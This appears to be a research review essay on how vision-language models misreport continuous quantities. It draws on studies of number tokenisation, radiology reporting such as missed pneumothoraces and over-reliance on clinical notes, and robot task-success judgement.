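Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They took 1,049 words, such as "robin" and "chair", that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories. People had also rated how typical each word was of its category. The researchers then clustered the embeddings of those words from more than 40 models.

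The clusters matched the human categories fairly well, with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The finer structure matched poorly. For most models, the similarity between an item's embedding and its category's, such as "robin" and "bird", correlated below 0.2 with people's ratings of how typical the item is. To measure compression, the researchers added the bits needed to identify an item's cluster to the average squared distance between each item and its cluster's centre. The models' clusters always scored lower, and therefore better, than the human categories.

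This seems to contradict Zaslavsky and colleagues, who found human categories close to optimal. But they measured accuracy in a colour space based on human vision, whereas Shani and colleagues measured distances between the models' embeddings. Shani and colleagues also formed the clusters with k-means, which is designed to minimise the square of that distance, so human categories would probably have scored worse whether humans or models compress more.

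The weak match with typicality is better evidence that models miss distinctions people care about, but it concerns word embeddings, not answers about pictures. The simple naming systems that Imel and Zaslavsky found are more relevant to colour reports.

### When a coarse answer becomes a misreport

"Blue" is a good answer for someone looking for the blue mug. But suppose a test strip for pool water turns one of three shades of orange, for pH 7.2, 7.5 or 7.8. The pool's owner needs to know which shade it is, so if the photograph showed the difference, "orange" is a misreport even though it is true. GLM4.1V's "blue" was not a misreport, because the prompt had asked for a simple name.

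The owner could then ask the model which patch on the printed chart matches the strip. If the model reliably picks the right patch, it had the information and lost it when choosing the word. A wrong pick could mean that the model lost the information earlier or that it is bad at comparing colours.

In a series of reports, coarse words can also hide a large change and show a small one. If a gauge's pressure reading rises from 4.1 to 6.9 bar, the report stays at "normal", but a further rise of 0.2 bar changes it to "high".

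### Numbers as strings of digits

Asking for a number removes the limit of 21 words, but it doesn't give the model a number line. Most language models write numbers one digit at a time, and some have a single token for each whole number up to 999. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, point out that standard training treats these tokens as unrelated categories. The usual loss, cross-entropy, adds up a penalty for each correct token $x_t$, given the picture, the question and the correct tokens before it:

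$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose the correct reading is 10.1 and two models write it digit by digit. The first gives every correct character a probability of 100% except the last digit, where it gives "1" 60% and "2" 40%. The second does the same except at the first digit, where it gives "1" 60% and "9" 40%. Both have a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, although the first risks answering 10.2 and the second 90.1.

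With enough training data, a model can learn from the examples which numbers are close. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is correct, and a gauge that looks as if it reads 10.1 may well read 10.2 but almost never 90.1. The risk that the model won't learn this is greatest for instruments and ranges that rarely appear in training.

Researchers have tried adding distance to the loss. *Number Token Loss* (Zausinger and colleagues, 2025) has two versions, which *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes. One compares the correct digit with the average of the predicted digits, so a model that gives half its probability to 1 and half to 9 gets a perfect score when the answer is 5. The other avoids this by weighting each digit's probability by its distance from the correct digit $x^*$:

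$$\sum_{x=0}^{9} P(x)\,|x-x^*|$$

This penalty still doesn't depend on the digit's place. For a reading of 10.1, the answers 10.2 and 20.1 are each wrong by one in a single digit, so they get the same penalty. *PanoGrounder* (2025), a system that locates objects in three-dimensional scenes, writes each coordinate as three digits and multiplies their penalties by 100, 10 and 1.

Place weights don't help when a small change alters several digits. If the correct reading is 7.0 and the model gives 6.9 more probability, the loss treats the wrong first digit as an error of a whole bar. A model that hasn't learned how the digits depend on each other might even combine digits from the two readings and answer 6.0 or 7.9.

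Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, argue against including numerical distance in the loss, because digits often serve as symbols, as in dates and addresses, and models don't represent them in numerical order. In one model they examined, the representation of 0 was closer to that of 8 than to that of 1. Their own loss leaves distance out and improved accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. But a near miss, though usually worthless in a calculation, can be useful in a measurement. Zuo and colleagues' distance-based loss improved accuracy on reading clocks and charts as well as on arithmetic.

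Another remedy could make reports coarser by relying on words again. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) trains models to score pictures as people would, and has them give a verbal judgement first and base the score on it. This may suit ratings of how a picture makes people feel. But with a gauge, a model that has already written "normal" might choose a typical normal value instead of reading the needle.

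### The step from 9 to 10

Written numbers also have boundaries where the number of digits changes, as between 9 and 10. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether six text-only models with 4 to 9 billion parameters represent the steps across these boundaries as larger than other steps. Cacioli put numbers into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and measured the distances between the models' representations of them.

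The test compared two predictions of those distances. The first used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms, $|\log x_i - \log x_j|$, so that 5 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 20. The second added a fixed amount to that difference whenever the two numbers lay on opposite sides of a boundary. The table shows how much adding the boundary improved the correlation with the measured distances, averaged over each model's main layers. For the invented words, the first prediction used their position in the order instead of logarithms.

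| What the sentences contained | Boundary tested | Change in correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 4 to 20 | 10 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| Numbers from 11 to 19 | 15 | negative in all six |
| Numbers from 70 to 130 | 100 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| Numbers from 130 to 170 | 150 | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| Temperatures from −20 to 100°C | Hot or cold, about 22°C | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| 17 invented words in a stated order | A point in the order | +0.004 to +0.017 |

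The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbouring numbers, while steps around 15 were about average. All six models showed the longer step, but only Gemma and Qwen could reliably sort the numbers into one-digit and two-digit numbers. Cacioli concludes that the format of the numbers is enough to produce the effect, even when a model can't reliably sort them by digit count.

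The results support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. In Llama 3, 9 and 10 are each a single token, so the input doesn't show that 10 has more digits. The model must have learned the difference from how people use the two numbers in text. Notation may be the ultimate cause, since it affects how people write about numbers, but in Llama the effect depends on learning. The boundaries at 10 and 100 are also rounder numbers than the controls at 15 and 150, so the controls don't rule out an effect of roundness.

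The temperature result is weak evidence that word categories have no such effect. "Hot" and "cold" have no sharp border, and the range included minus signs and a three-digit number, which might have hidden a small effect. Changing the units would be a cleaner test of notation. In pounds per square inch, the change from two digits to three comes at about 6.9 bar, where a reading in bar keeps the same number of digits. If the longer step moved when the units changed, the pressure itself couldn't be the cause.

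So far there is little sign that these longer steps cause misreports. The four models that could do the task chose the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time. They were slightly more confident when the numbers lay on opposite sides of a boundary. Cacioli shifted Llama's representations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the model's confidence considerably at layer 5 but hardly at all in the middle and later layers, where the boundary was clearest.

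## Misreports in medical imaging

Radiologists describe many continuous quantities with a few words. A nodule is small or large, fluid in the lungs is mild, moderate or severe, and a diagnosis is possible or probable. Models trained on radiologists' reports learn the same vocabulary, and some of these words cover cases that doctors would treat differently.

### A nodule that grows from 5 to 7 mm

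A lung nodule is a spot on a scan up to 3 cm across. About a quarter of chest CT scans show one, and about 95% of nodules are benign. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors, calls a nodule small if it is less than 8 mm across. "Small nodule" therefore fits a 5 mm nodule, and still fits it a year later if it has grown to 7 mm.

The advice to the patient is different, though. Someone with a single solid nodule under 6 mm and no risk factors needs no further scans, while a nodule of 6 to 8 mm calls for another CT scan after 6 to 12 months. These rules come from the Fleischner Society's current guidelines, *Guidelines for management of incidental pulmonary nodules detected on CT images* (MacMahon, Naidich and colleagues, 2017). The review and the editorial published with it, Lam's *Pulmonary nodule management*, still relied on them in August 2026. A randomised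 trial that Ryu (2026) summarises in *Less intensive follow-up of small pulmonary nodules does not significantly increase risk* did not establish that less intensive follow-up is no worse, so it gives doctors no clear reason to relax the schedule.

The growth itself also matters. The review treats an increase of 1.5 mm or more as significant, and going from 5 to 7 mm nearly triples a nodule's volume. If both reports read "small nodule", the second is a misreport because it omits a change that the scans showed and the doctor needed to know about.

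A number can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Some nodules have a solid core inside a hazier region, and doctors base follow-up on the size of the core. A 17 mm nodule with a 5 mm core falls under the rule for nodules below 6 mm, so reporting only "17 mm" would suggest the wrong follow-up.

The example shows how a category could cause a misreport, but not whether the word "small" affects what a model can tell apart. Researchers could test this by showing a model nodules of 5 and 7 mm, which are both small, and nodules of 7 and 9 mm, which fall on opposite sides of the 8 mm boundary. Both pairs differ by 2 mm, but the difference is proportionally smaller in the second pair. If models still distinguished the second pair better, that would be good evidence of a category effect. None of the medical studies below made this comparison.

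### Measurements in millimetres

Asking for a measurement avoids the word "small", but most models measure very badly. In *MedVision*, Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) gave 17 off-the-shelf VLMs scans of tumours and other lesions, along with the pixel size, and asked for each lesion's length and width. The best model, Gemma4 with 31 billion parameters, was off by 72.6% on average. The other 16 were off by more than 100%, a larger error than they would have made by answering zero every time.

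Yao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such measurements, which reduced the average error to 26.0%. On a 7 mm nodule, that would be an error of 1.8 mm, almost as much as the nodule had grown. The 1.8 mm figure is a rough estimate, because most of the lesions in the test were much larger tumours in organs such as the brain, kidney and liver.

Vocabulary doesn't explain much of this error. The trained model first wrote the coordinates of the lesion's ends and then calculated the distance between them. When the researchers had a program do the arithmetic, the error hardly changed (26.3%), so the coordinates themselves were wrong. Yao and colleagues blame limited visual perception, but some of the error could have arisen when the model wrote the coordinates as digits. A probe that read the coordinates directly from the model's representations would help separate these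 two sources of error.

An inaccurate measurement can still put a tumour in the right category. The trained model's sizes for kidney tumours were off by 27.5% on average, but when Yao and colleagues converted them into cancer stages using standard size limits, the stages agreed well with the true ones (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That may be enough for a doctor who only needs the stage, but not for one checking whether a tumour has shrunk during treatment, since a tumour can shrink a good deal without changing stage.

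### Severity, certainty and side

*Distribution-Based Masked Medical Vision-Language Model Using Structured Reports* (Gowda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares six models that graded fluid in the lungs from 0 to 3 on chest X-rays. After training on graded examples, the models were right 69 to 76% of the time. They chose a grade and didn't write a report. Accuracy counts confusing grades 1 and 2 the same as confusing 0 and 3, so the result doesn't show whether the errors were mostly between neighbouring grades.

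Automatic checks can catch a wrong severity word more easily than a coarse one. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tests whether models can find several kinds of error, including "mild" in place of "severe", "small" in place of "large", and "left" in place of "right". The models see only text, and compare a report's conclusion with its findings. If both parts call the growing nodule small, the models have no contradiction to find.

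Words such as "possible" divide up probability much as "small" divides up size. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) scores the visual evidence for each condition. It counts a report as hedging if the score is at least 0.6 but the report mentions the condition only in uncertain language, and as a contradiction if the score is 0.2 or lower but the report affirms the condition. The check misses some overconfident wording, because a report can firmly state a condition that scores only 0.3 and still pass.

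Naming the wrong side of the body is a simpler error than dividing a continuous quantity too coarsely, because the report is just false. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) includes an exploratory review of 22 cases, in which reviewers found a wrong location or side in 3, incorrect or unsupported content in 13 and a missed major finding in 15. The sample is too small for reliable rates, but in these cases missed major findings were far more common than wrong locations or sides.

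The reviewers also found unsupported comparisons with earlier scans. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) tested five VLMs on emergency department X-rays, and two of them, MAIRA-2 and Lingshu, also wrote comparison statements. Radiologists often compare scans, so models probably learn phrases like "unchanged since the previous study" from their reports. In the nodule example, an invented "unchanged" would be worse than "small" because it would be false.

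### Two models that found no collapsed lungs

The most detailed study of a missed finding concerns pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Untreated, it can kill within hours. On an X-ray, the edge of the collapsed lung often appears as a thin line.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five open models on 6,048 questions about X-rays from the public ChestX-ray14 collection. Each question asked whether there was evidence of one of seven findings, and required a "yes" or "no" followed by a short explanation. For each finding, 432 X-rays showed it and 432 did not, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%. The two groups had the same mix of ages and sexes.

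| Model | Accuracy on all seven findings | Collapsed lungs found, ChestX-ray14 | Collapsed lungs found, radiologist-drawn masks | Grounding score, all findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 37.7% | 47.0% | 0.418 |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67.1% | 86.1% | 0.457 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.091 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.075 |

The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "yes" to only 1.4% of the questions, so Kale and Bajwa left it out of most of the analysis.

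HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces), and their explanations expressed no doubt. On one X-ray, Qwen described the clear space that a pneumothorax leaves between the lung and the chest wall, and wrote that it was absent. HuatuoGPT wrote that the lungs were well expanded. MedGemma and Lingshu identified the pneumothorax on the same X-ray and mentioned the line at the lung's edge.

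The two models had some success with infiltrations (hazy areas in the lung). HuatuoGPT found 64% of them, and Qwen found 40%. A high detection rate can also come with many false positives. MedGemma found 94.7% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, but it also reported atelectasis in about 68% of the X-rays without it.

Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simple explanations for the pneumothorax result:

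- **Resolution.** Qwen found none of 100 collapsed lungs at 512 pixels, and none at the original 1,024.
- **Other findings in the picture.** On the 210 X-rays where pneumothorax was the only labelled finding, HuatuoGPT and Qwen still found none, while Lingshu found 60%.
- **The wording of the prompt.** Qwen never answered "yes" to a positive case under any of four prompts, one of which cast it as a radiologist. When HuatuoGPT had to answer in one word, it found 79.2% of nodules but only 6.2% of collapsed lungs.
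- **Model size.** A Qwen2.5-VL model with 72 billion parameters found 19 of the 432 (4.4%). A larger MedGemma improved much more, from 37.7% to 56.5%.

The ChestX-ray14 labels come from written reports and contain errors. Some X-rays show patients after treatment, with a chest tube in place and the air already drained. So Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on 864 images from SIIM-ACR, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand. HuatuoGPT, Qwen and MedVLM-R1 again found none of the 432 cases. They missed even the 144 largest, which covered 1.2% to 7.2% of the image.

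### The grounding score

An accuracy figure doesn't show whether an answer depended on the picture. Kale and Bajwa therefore asked each question again with two altered inputs. In one, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient who had the opposite label, taken from the same view. In the other, they kept the X-ray but rotated it by up to 2 degrees, changed its brightness by up to 5% and compressed it slightly. The grounding score is

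$$\text{grounding} = P(\text{answer flips}\mid\text{swap}) - P(\text{answer flips}\mid\text{small alteration})$$

A perfect model would score 1, because its answer would always change with the patient and never with the brightness. A model that answered at random would change its answer equally often in both cases and score 0. Kale and Bajwa leave the score undefined for a model that never changes its answer, such as Qwen on the SIIM-ACR images.

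The score comes close to measuring whether a report is faithful, meaning that it changes when the relevant fact changes, but it covers only yes-or-no answers. It wouldn't show whether a model distinguished a small pneumothorax from a large one. The swap also changes everything else about the patient. If most patients with a pneumothorax have a chest tube, a model that looked only for tubes could score well.

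### Was the failure language-shaped?

Lingshu, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with further medical training, found 67% of the collapsed lungs on the same X-rays, so the images did contain the evidence.

But there is no evidence that the error depended on a word boundary or a missing name. HuatuoGPT and Qwen used the word "pneumothorax" correctly and could describe what one looks like. It is still unclear whether different vocabulary would help, because the four prompts changed the format of the question but not the name of the finding. Researchers could test this by asking whether there is air between the lung and the chest wall. The models' explanations suggest that this wouldn't help, since the models also denied that the signs of pneumothorax were present. However, they produced those explanations after answering "no", so the explanations may only reflect consistency with that answer.

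This is therefore a serious misreport, but the evidence does not show that language-shaped categories cause it. Three explanations remain: the models encode the finding but suppress it at the output, they encode it too weakly, or they have learned to answer "no" by default.

Kale and Bajwa tested for suppression by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. They also trained linear probes on the last layer of each model. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

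| Model | Probability of "yes" when a lung had collapsed | AUC of the model's own preference | Probe AUC, ChestX-ray14 | Probe AUC, radiologist-drawn masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.368 | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.715 | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.253 | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.026 | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.716 |

Qwen's average confidence across all 864 pneumothorax questions was 97.6%, although it was right only half the time. But its preference for "no" was slightly weaker when a lung had collapsed, and the probe could distinguish the cases better than chance. Kale and Bajwa conclude that Qwen encodes the finding but suppresses it in its output, though they note that the encoding is weaker than in the working models.

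The weak encoding probably matters more than the word "suppressed" suggests. Suppose the scores for positive and negative cases follow two bell curves of equal width. The best accuracy that any cut-off between "yes" and "no" can reach on a balanced set is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Lingshu's own preference this gives 76%, close to the 76.7% it actually scored. For Qwen it gives only 56%, and for HuatuoGPT 60%. Even with the probes on the SIIM-ACR images, the figures are only 66% and 68%. A badly placed cut-off explains why the two models found no cases at all, but moving it would still leave them well behind Lingshu.

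The probe results may also overstate what the models encode. When Kale and Bajwa used only the 92 positive ChestX-ray14 images without a visible chest tube, Lingshu's AUC fell to 0.598, and Qwen's and HuatuoGPT's fell below 0.5. The probes could still have relied on tubes in the SIIM-ACR images, because a patient can have both a pneumothorax and a tube. Kale and Bajwa regard the SIIM-ACR result as decisive because a radiologist confirmed that air was present in each positive case, but this rules out only cases where the air had already gone.

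### A learned habit of answering "no"

Radiology reports often list what is absent, and "no pneumothorax" is a stock phrase. A model that has seen it thousands of times might repeat it whatever the X-ray shows. Consistent with this, Qwen answered "yes" to only 8.9% of all questions, and its probability of "yes" on positive cases was lower for pneumothorax than for any other finding. However, Kale and Bajwa did not trace the training data and did not identify the cause.

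Experimental evidence suggests that such a habit can form. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation* (Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) describes training a system to write reports on chest CT scans. About 90% of the text in the training reports described normal anatomy, which a language model can predict without using the scan. In early runs, performance peaked within four passes through the data and then collapsed as the system learned to write fluent descriptions of healthy lungs.

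Bumgardner and colleagues then removed the descriptions of normal anatomy from the training text, except for one short sentence for scans with no abnormalities. The best F1 score, which combines how many findings a report includes with how many of its claims are right, rose from 0.304 to 0.427, and the collapse stopped. This shows that too much normal text can teach a model to neglect the image. But the cause is class imbalance, which could have the same effect even if the reports used a much finer vocabulary.

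A reluctance to say "yes" can't fully explain HuatuoGPT's errors. The one-word prompt made it answer "yes" far more often about nodules and fluid around the lungs, but its false alarms rose by about as much, so it remained just as poor at telling which patients had them.

### How much information reaches the answer

Bumgardner and colleagues also measured how well simple predictors could identify 18 abnormalities at different points in their system. The system's vision encoder had learned from CT scans without text, so captions could not have distorted what it learned.

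| Where they measured | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 0.447 |
| Probe on the visual tokens in the language model's format | 0.495 |
| The system's own classifier | 0.465 |
| Reports after training on abnormal findings only | 0.422 |
| Reports after further training on full reports | 0.429 |

The score rose from 0.447 to 0.495 because training had made existing information about the patient easier to read, not because the later stage added any. Some of that information was then lost in writing the reports. But the drop from 0.495 to 0.429 is small compared with the gap between 0.495 and a perfect score of 1, so most of what the reports missed was already hard for a probe to read.

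The final reports mentioned a nodule in 56% of the scans that had one, and about half of all mentions were wrong. The scoring recorded only whether a nodule was present. For this system, detecting nodules is a more basic problem than describing their size.

Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, found that the probe-report gap seen earlier with everyday pictures was larger with medical images. They used multiple-choice questions from three medical image collections. For each model, they trained probes on up to 1,000 labelled examples and compared the probes' answers with the model's written answers.

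| Model | Written answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 67.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-4B | 57.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-27B | 69.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 81.9% |

The larger Gemma model beat the smaller one by 12 points in written answers but by only 2.5 with probes, so most of its advantage was in expressing the answer. Changing the position of the right option also moved the accuracy of written answers by up to 10 points, an effect unrelated to medical vocabulary. Across 14 pairs of general models and their medical versions, medical training didn't consistently make the answers easier for a probe to read.

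The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on examples of the test questions and the models were not. A probe on the last token of the prompt also has access to the question, so it may learn which answers are usual for certain questions as well as reading what the model has encoded about the image.

### When the clinical notes disagree with the X-ray

In a hospital, a model usually receives notes along with the image. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, each paired with clinical text from the same patient. It then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

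| Model | Matching text and X-ray | Opposite text | Opposite X-ray | Text only | X-ray only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |

The X-ray did not improve the accuracy of Gemini or MedGemma. Gemini scored 17% when the diagnosis in the text was reversed, which is exactly what a model would score if it ignored the X-ray, since text that is right 83% of the time is right only 17% of the time once reversed. The accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model, fell from 76% to 28% with the reversed text.

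Restrepo and colleagues describe this as over-reliance on text, but the models' poor reading of X-rays may explain much of it. If one source is right 83% of the time and the other 68%, and there is no indication of how clear either one is, it is best to follow the more accurate source whenever they disagree. A better model would detect when an X-ray was clear enough to override the notes. Whatever the cause, a doctor who wants an independent second opinion gets the notes repeated back. The failure is in how the models combine sources, so a model with perfect categories could still have it.

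Irrelevant text did less harm to GPT-5 and Gemini. Adding up to five unrelated reports, such as those for a knee X-ray or a brain scan, lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 84% and Gemini's from 86% to 85%. MedGemma 1.5 dropped from 85% to 71%. Some weaker models also changed their answers often when Restrepo and colleagues rephrased the question without changing its meaning. This is an effect of wording, but not of where category boundaries fall along a physical quantity.

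GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest commercial models in any of these studies, and the leading models of late 2026 may read X-rays better. If those models were nearly as accurate from the X-ray alone as from text, the same swap would be a much stronger test of whether they rely too much on text.

### AI that doesn't write a report

AI can help with medical images without putting its findings into sentences. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. The AI marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms.

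A score from 1 to 10 is also coarse, but it suits the decision about how many radiologists should read a mammogram. The radiologists could still examine the full images for any detail missing from the score.

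## Misreports by robots and sensor monitors

A robot often acts on its own report at once, whereas a radiologist can compare an AI's report with the scan before anyone treats the patient. If the robot wrongly reports that a part is in place, it starts the next step, and nobody may notice the error until the part falls out.

Robots use words at several stages of a task. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that plans what a robot does. In one example, the robot is instructed in words to put a blue pen into a black pen holder. The planning model identifies and locates the objects, and can pass each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and an instruction into movements. The planning model then judges from several camera views whether the pen is in the holder, which determines whether the robot tries again or moves on. If the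 attempt failed, an operator may also want an explanation. A pen can stand in the holder, lean on its rim or lie beside it, and somebody has to decide which of those positions count as "in".

### When the layout overrides the instruction

The most tightly controlled experiments vary the instruction. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. They set up the scene for one task, gave the model the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene, and checked which task it completed.

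In one set of tasks, the scene was always the same and had ten possible goals, so the model could identify the task only from the instruction. It completed the instructed task on 97% of trials. In another set, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the model could have learned to recognise the task from the layout. It completed the instructed task on 0 to 1% of these trials and the layout's usual task on 97 to 100%. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference. A single model trained on all the tasks together followed the instruction on 98% of trials in the first set and 0% in the second, so the checkpoint did not cause the difference.

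A second model, π0.5, also followed the instruction on 97% of trials when nothing else identified the task. When the layout pointed to a different task, π0.5 completed the instructed task on 28% of trials, the layout's task on 30% and neither on 42%. The conflict often stopped the robot from finishing either task, but it didn't make π0.5 ignore the instruction.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that models learn to use an instruction only to the extent that it adds information beyond what the scene provides. To test this, they painted a coloured square, with a different colour for each task, on every training picture for the ten-goal scene. The square made the instruction redundant, but the model never learned to use the square. It still followed conflicting instructions on 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. Their explanation is that the model could already do the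 tasks from the instruction and didn't need a new cue. Redundancy alone therefore doesn't determine which cue a model ignores.

These are errors of action rather than reporting, since a robot that moved the wrong object might still correctly report which object it moved. They also aren't language-shaped in the sense used here, because the words had too little influence rather than too much.

### Judging whether a task is done

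Reports of success bear more directly on the question. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources. They gave 13 VLMs the instruction and the pictures or video for each attempt, and asked whether the task had succeeded. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77.

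When failures are common, a model that judges most attempts correctly can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. Suppose a robot succeeds on 200 of 1,000 attempts, and a model judges 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly. It will label 154 successes and 184 failures as successes. Developers use such labels to choose training data and to reward robots, so a robot could learn from failed attempts as if they were good examples.

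The scores varied widely with the kind of evidence. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 0.95 on one set of deliberately staged failures. In the main comparison, no model scored above 0.60 on attempts to fit parts together on a task board, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated. That set had only 124 attempts, so the margin of error is about 0.09 either way, and even the best model was barely better than guessing.

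Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma's reasoning on attempts it had misjudged. When a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer, Gemma wrote, "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but reported success without answering the question. It reported that a bolt was inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. It also reported that the robot was holding some grapes that appeared to be between its jaws in one camera view, although two other cameras showed them on the table.

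In the drawer example, Gemma's vocabulary wasn't too coarse, because it had the words for the distinction and used them. The problem may have been the instruction, since "in the drawer" has no exact boundary if nobody has said how far inside the toy must be. Replacing "in" with a measurable condition, such as "completely behind the drawer's front edge", would show whether the wording was the cause. Wording can't explain the grapes example, because both "held" and "on the table" were available and only one was true.

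Navasardyan and colleagues describe a general bias towards reporting success when the evidence is ambiguous. They acknowledge that they read individual cases without a fixed protocol and mainly from one model. Some models leaned the other way. RoboFAC, which its developers trained to detect failures, correctly labeled all 30 failures in one balanced set, but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. About 80% of the attempts in its developers' test were failures, so its published accuracy of 80.6% was close to what it would have scored by always answering "failure". Its bias towards reporting failure looks like an effect of class imbalance rather than of words.

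### Where the judgement goes wrong

According to Navasardyan and colleagues, the detail that decides the answer often takes up only a few dozen pixels. They had Gemini 3 Flash mark the relevant part of the picture, cropped the picture to that part and asked Gemini the same question again. Its average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 judgements and introduced 160 new errors. Because the wording stayed the same, vocabulary alone can't explain the 223 errors that cropping corrected.

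Low resolution doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. With Gemma as the judge, the average rose from 0.768 for the full picture to 0.787 for the crop. Blacking out everything outside the marked area, which keeps the important part the same size, gave 0.784, while enlarging the crop gave only 0.774. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from removing distractions. On the task board, though, cropping raised Gemini's score only from 0.567 to 0.591, so the hardest judgements stayed close to chance.

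Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, provides evidence that a vision encoder can supply the information such judgements need. Chen trained only the language model in a VLM, using 52,598 recorded attempts, and left the encoder unchanged. The VLM reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts, all by one type of robot arm, so the encoder must have passed on enough evidence for nearly all of those judgements. A high average can still hide poor results on near misses. The result also may not hold for other robots, since all five specialised models in FailBench that could be compared with the general models they were built from did slightly or clearly worse than those models.

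Detection also depends on the kind of failure, but studies disagree about which kinds are hard to detect. *Guardian* (2025), a model trained to detect robot failures, caught 96% of attempts that made no progress, 89% of imprecise grasps or pushes and 86% of cases where the gripper didn't close. It caught only 61% of cases where the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong position or state. Navasardyan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the cases models usually missed included grasps that slipped or closed on nothing.

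The recordings may explain the difference. Guardian's figures come mostly from collections made for the same project, and some of the failures in them were edited versions of successful attempts, so the editing may have left obvious traces. In FailBench, Guardian scored 0.85 on one of its own collections but averaged about 0.60 on the eleven outside sources. Its difficulty with final positions is still informative, because position varies continuously and the model has to classify small errors as success or failure.

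### What "success" leaves out

A correct report of "success" can cover a wide range of outcomes. One of FailBench's sources had rated attempts from 0 to 9, and Navasardyan and colleagues counted every rating from 2 to 9 as a success. This cutoff is reasonable for a yes-or-no test, but a factory might accept a part that scored 9 and reject one that scored 2.

FailBench also leaves out the borderline attempts from several sources, including those rated "suboptimal" or nearly complete. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the cases that would show most clearly whether models exaggerate the difference between a near miss and a bare success. The comparison suggested for lung nodules would help here too. If a peg has to go at least 18 mm into a hole, depths of 17 and 19 mm fall on opposite sides of the limit, while 13 and 15 mm are both failures. FailBench can't be used to test whether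 models tell the first pair apart better, because it records only whether each attempt succeeded.

In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) tested a more detailed report. Their model, released in July 2026, had to place each video frame in one of five progress bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more often than the other models they compared. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the bands were equally common.

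The bands make the result hard to interpret. Tasks that are 39% and 41% complete fall into different bands. As with the grades for fluid in the lungs, confusing the two lowers the accuracy figure as much as mistaking a task that has just begun for one that is nearly finished. Asking for a percentage and measuring the average error would avoid this.

Hansen and Xu did measure how far off the model was in another test, where it had to find the moment when something important happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its average error was 0.96 seconds. A robot pouring 30 ml a second with that error would pour about 29 ml too much or too little. An engineer can judge whether that amount is acceptable, but couldn't do so from a band.

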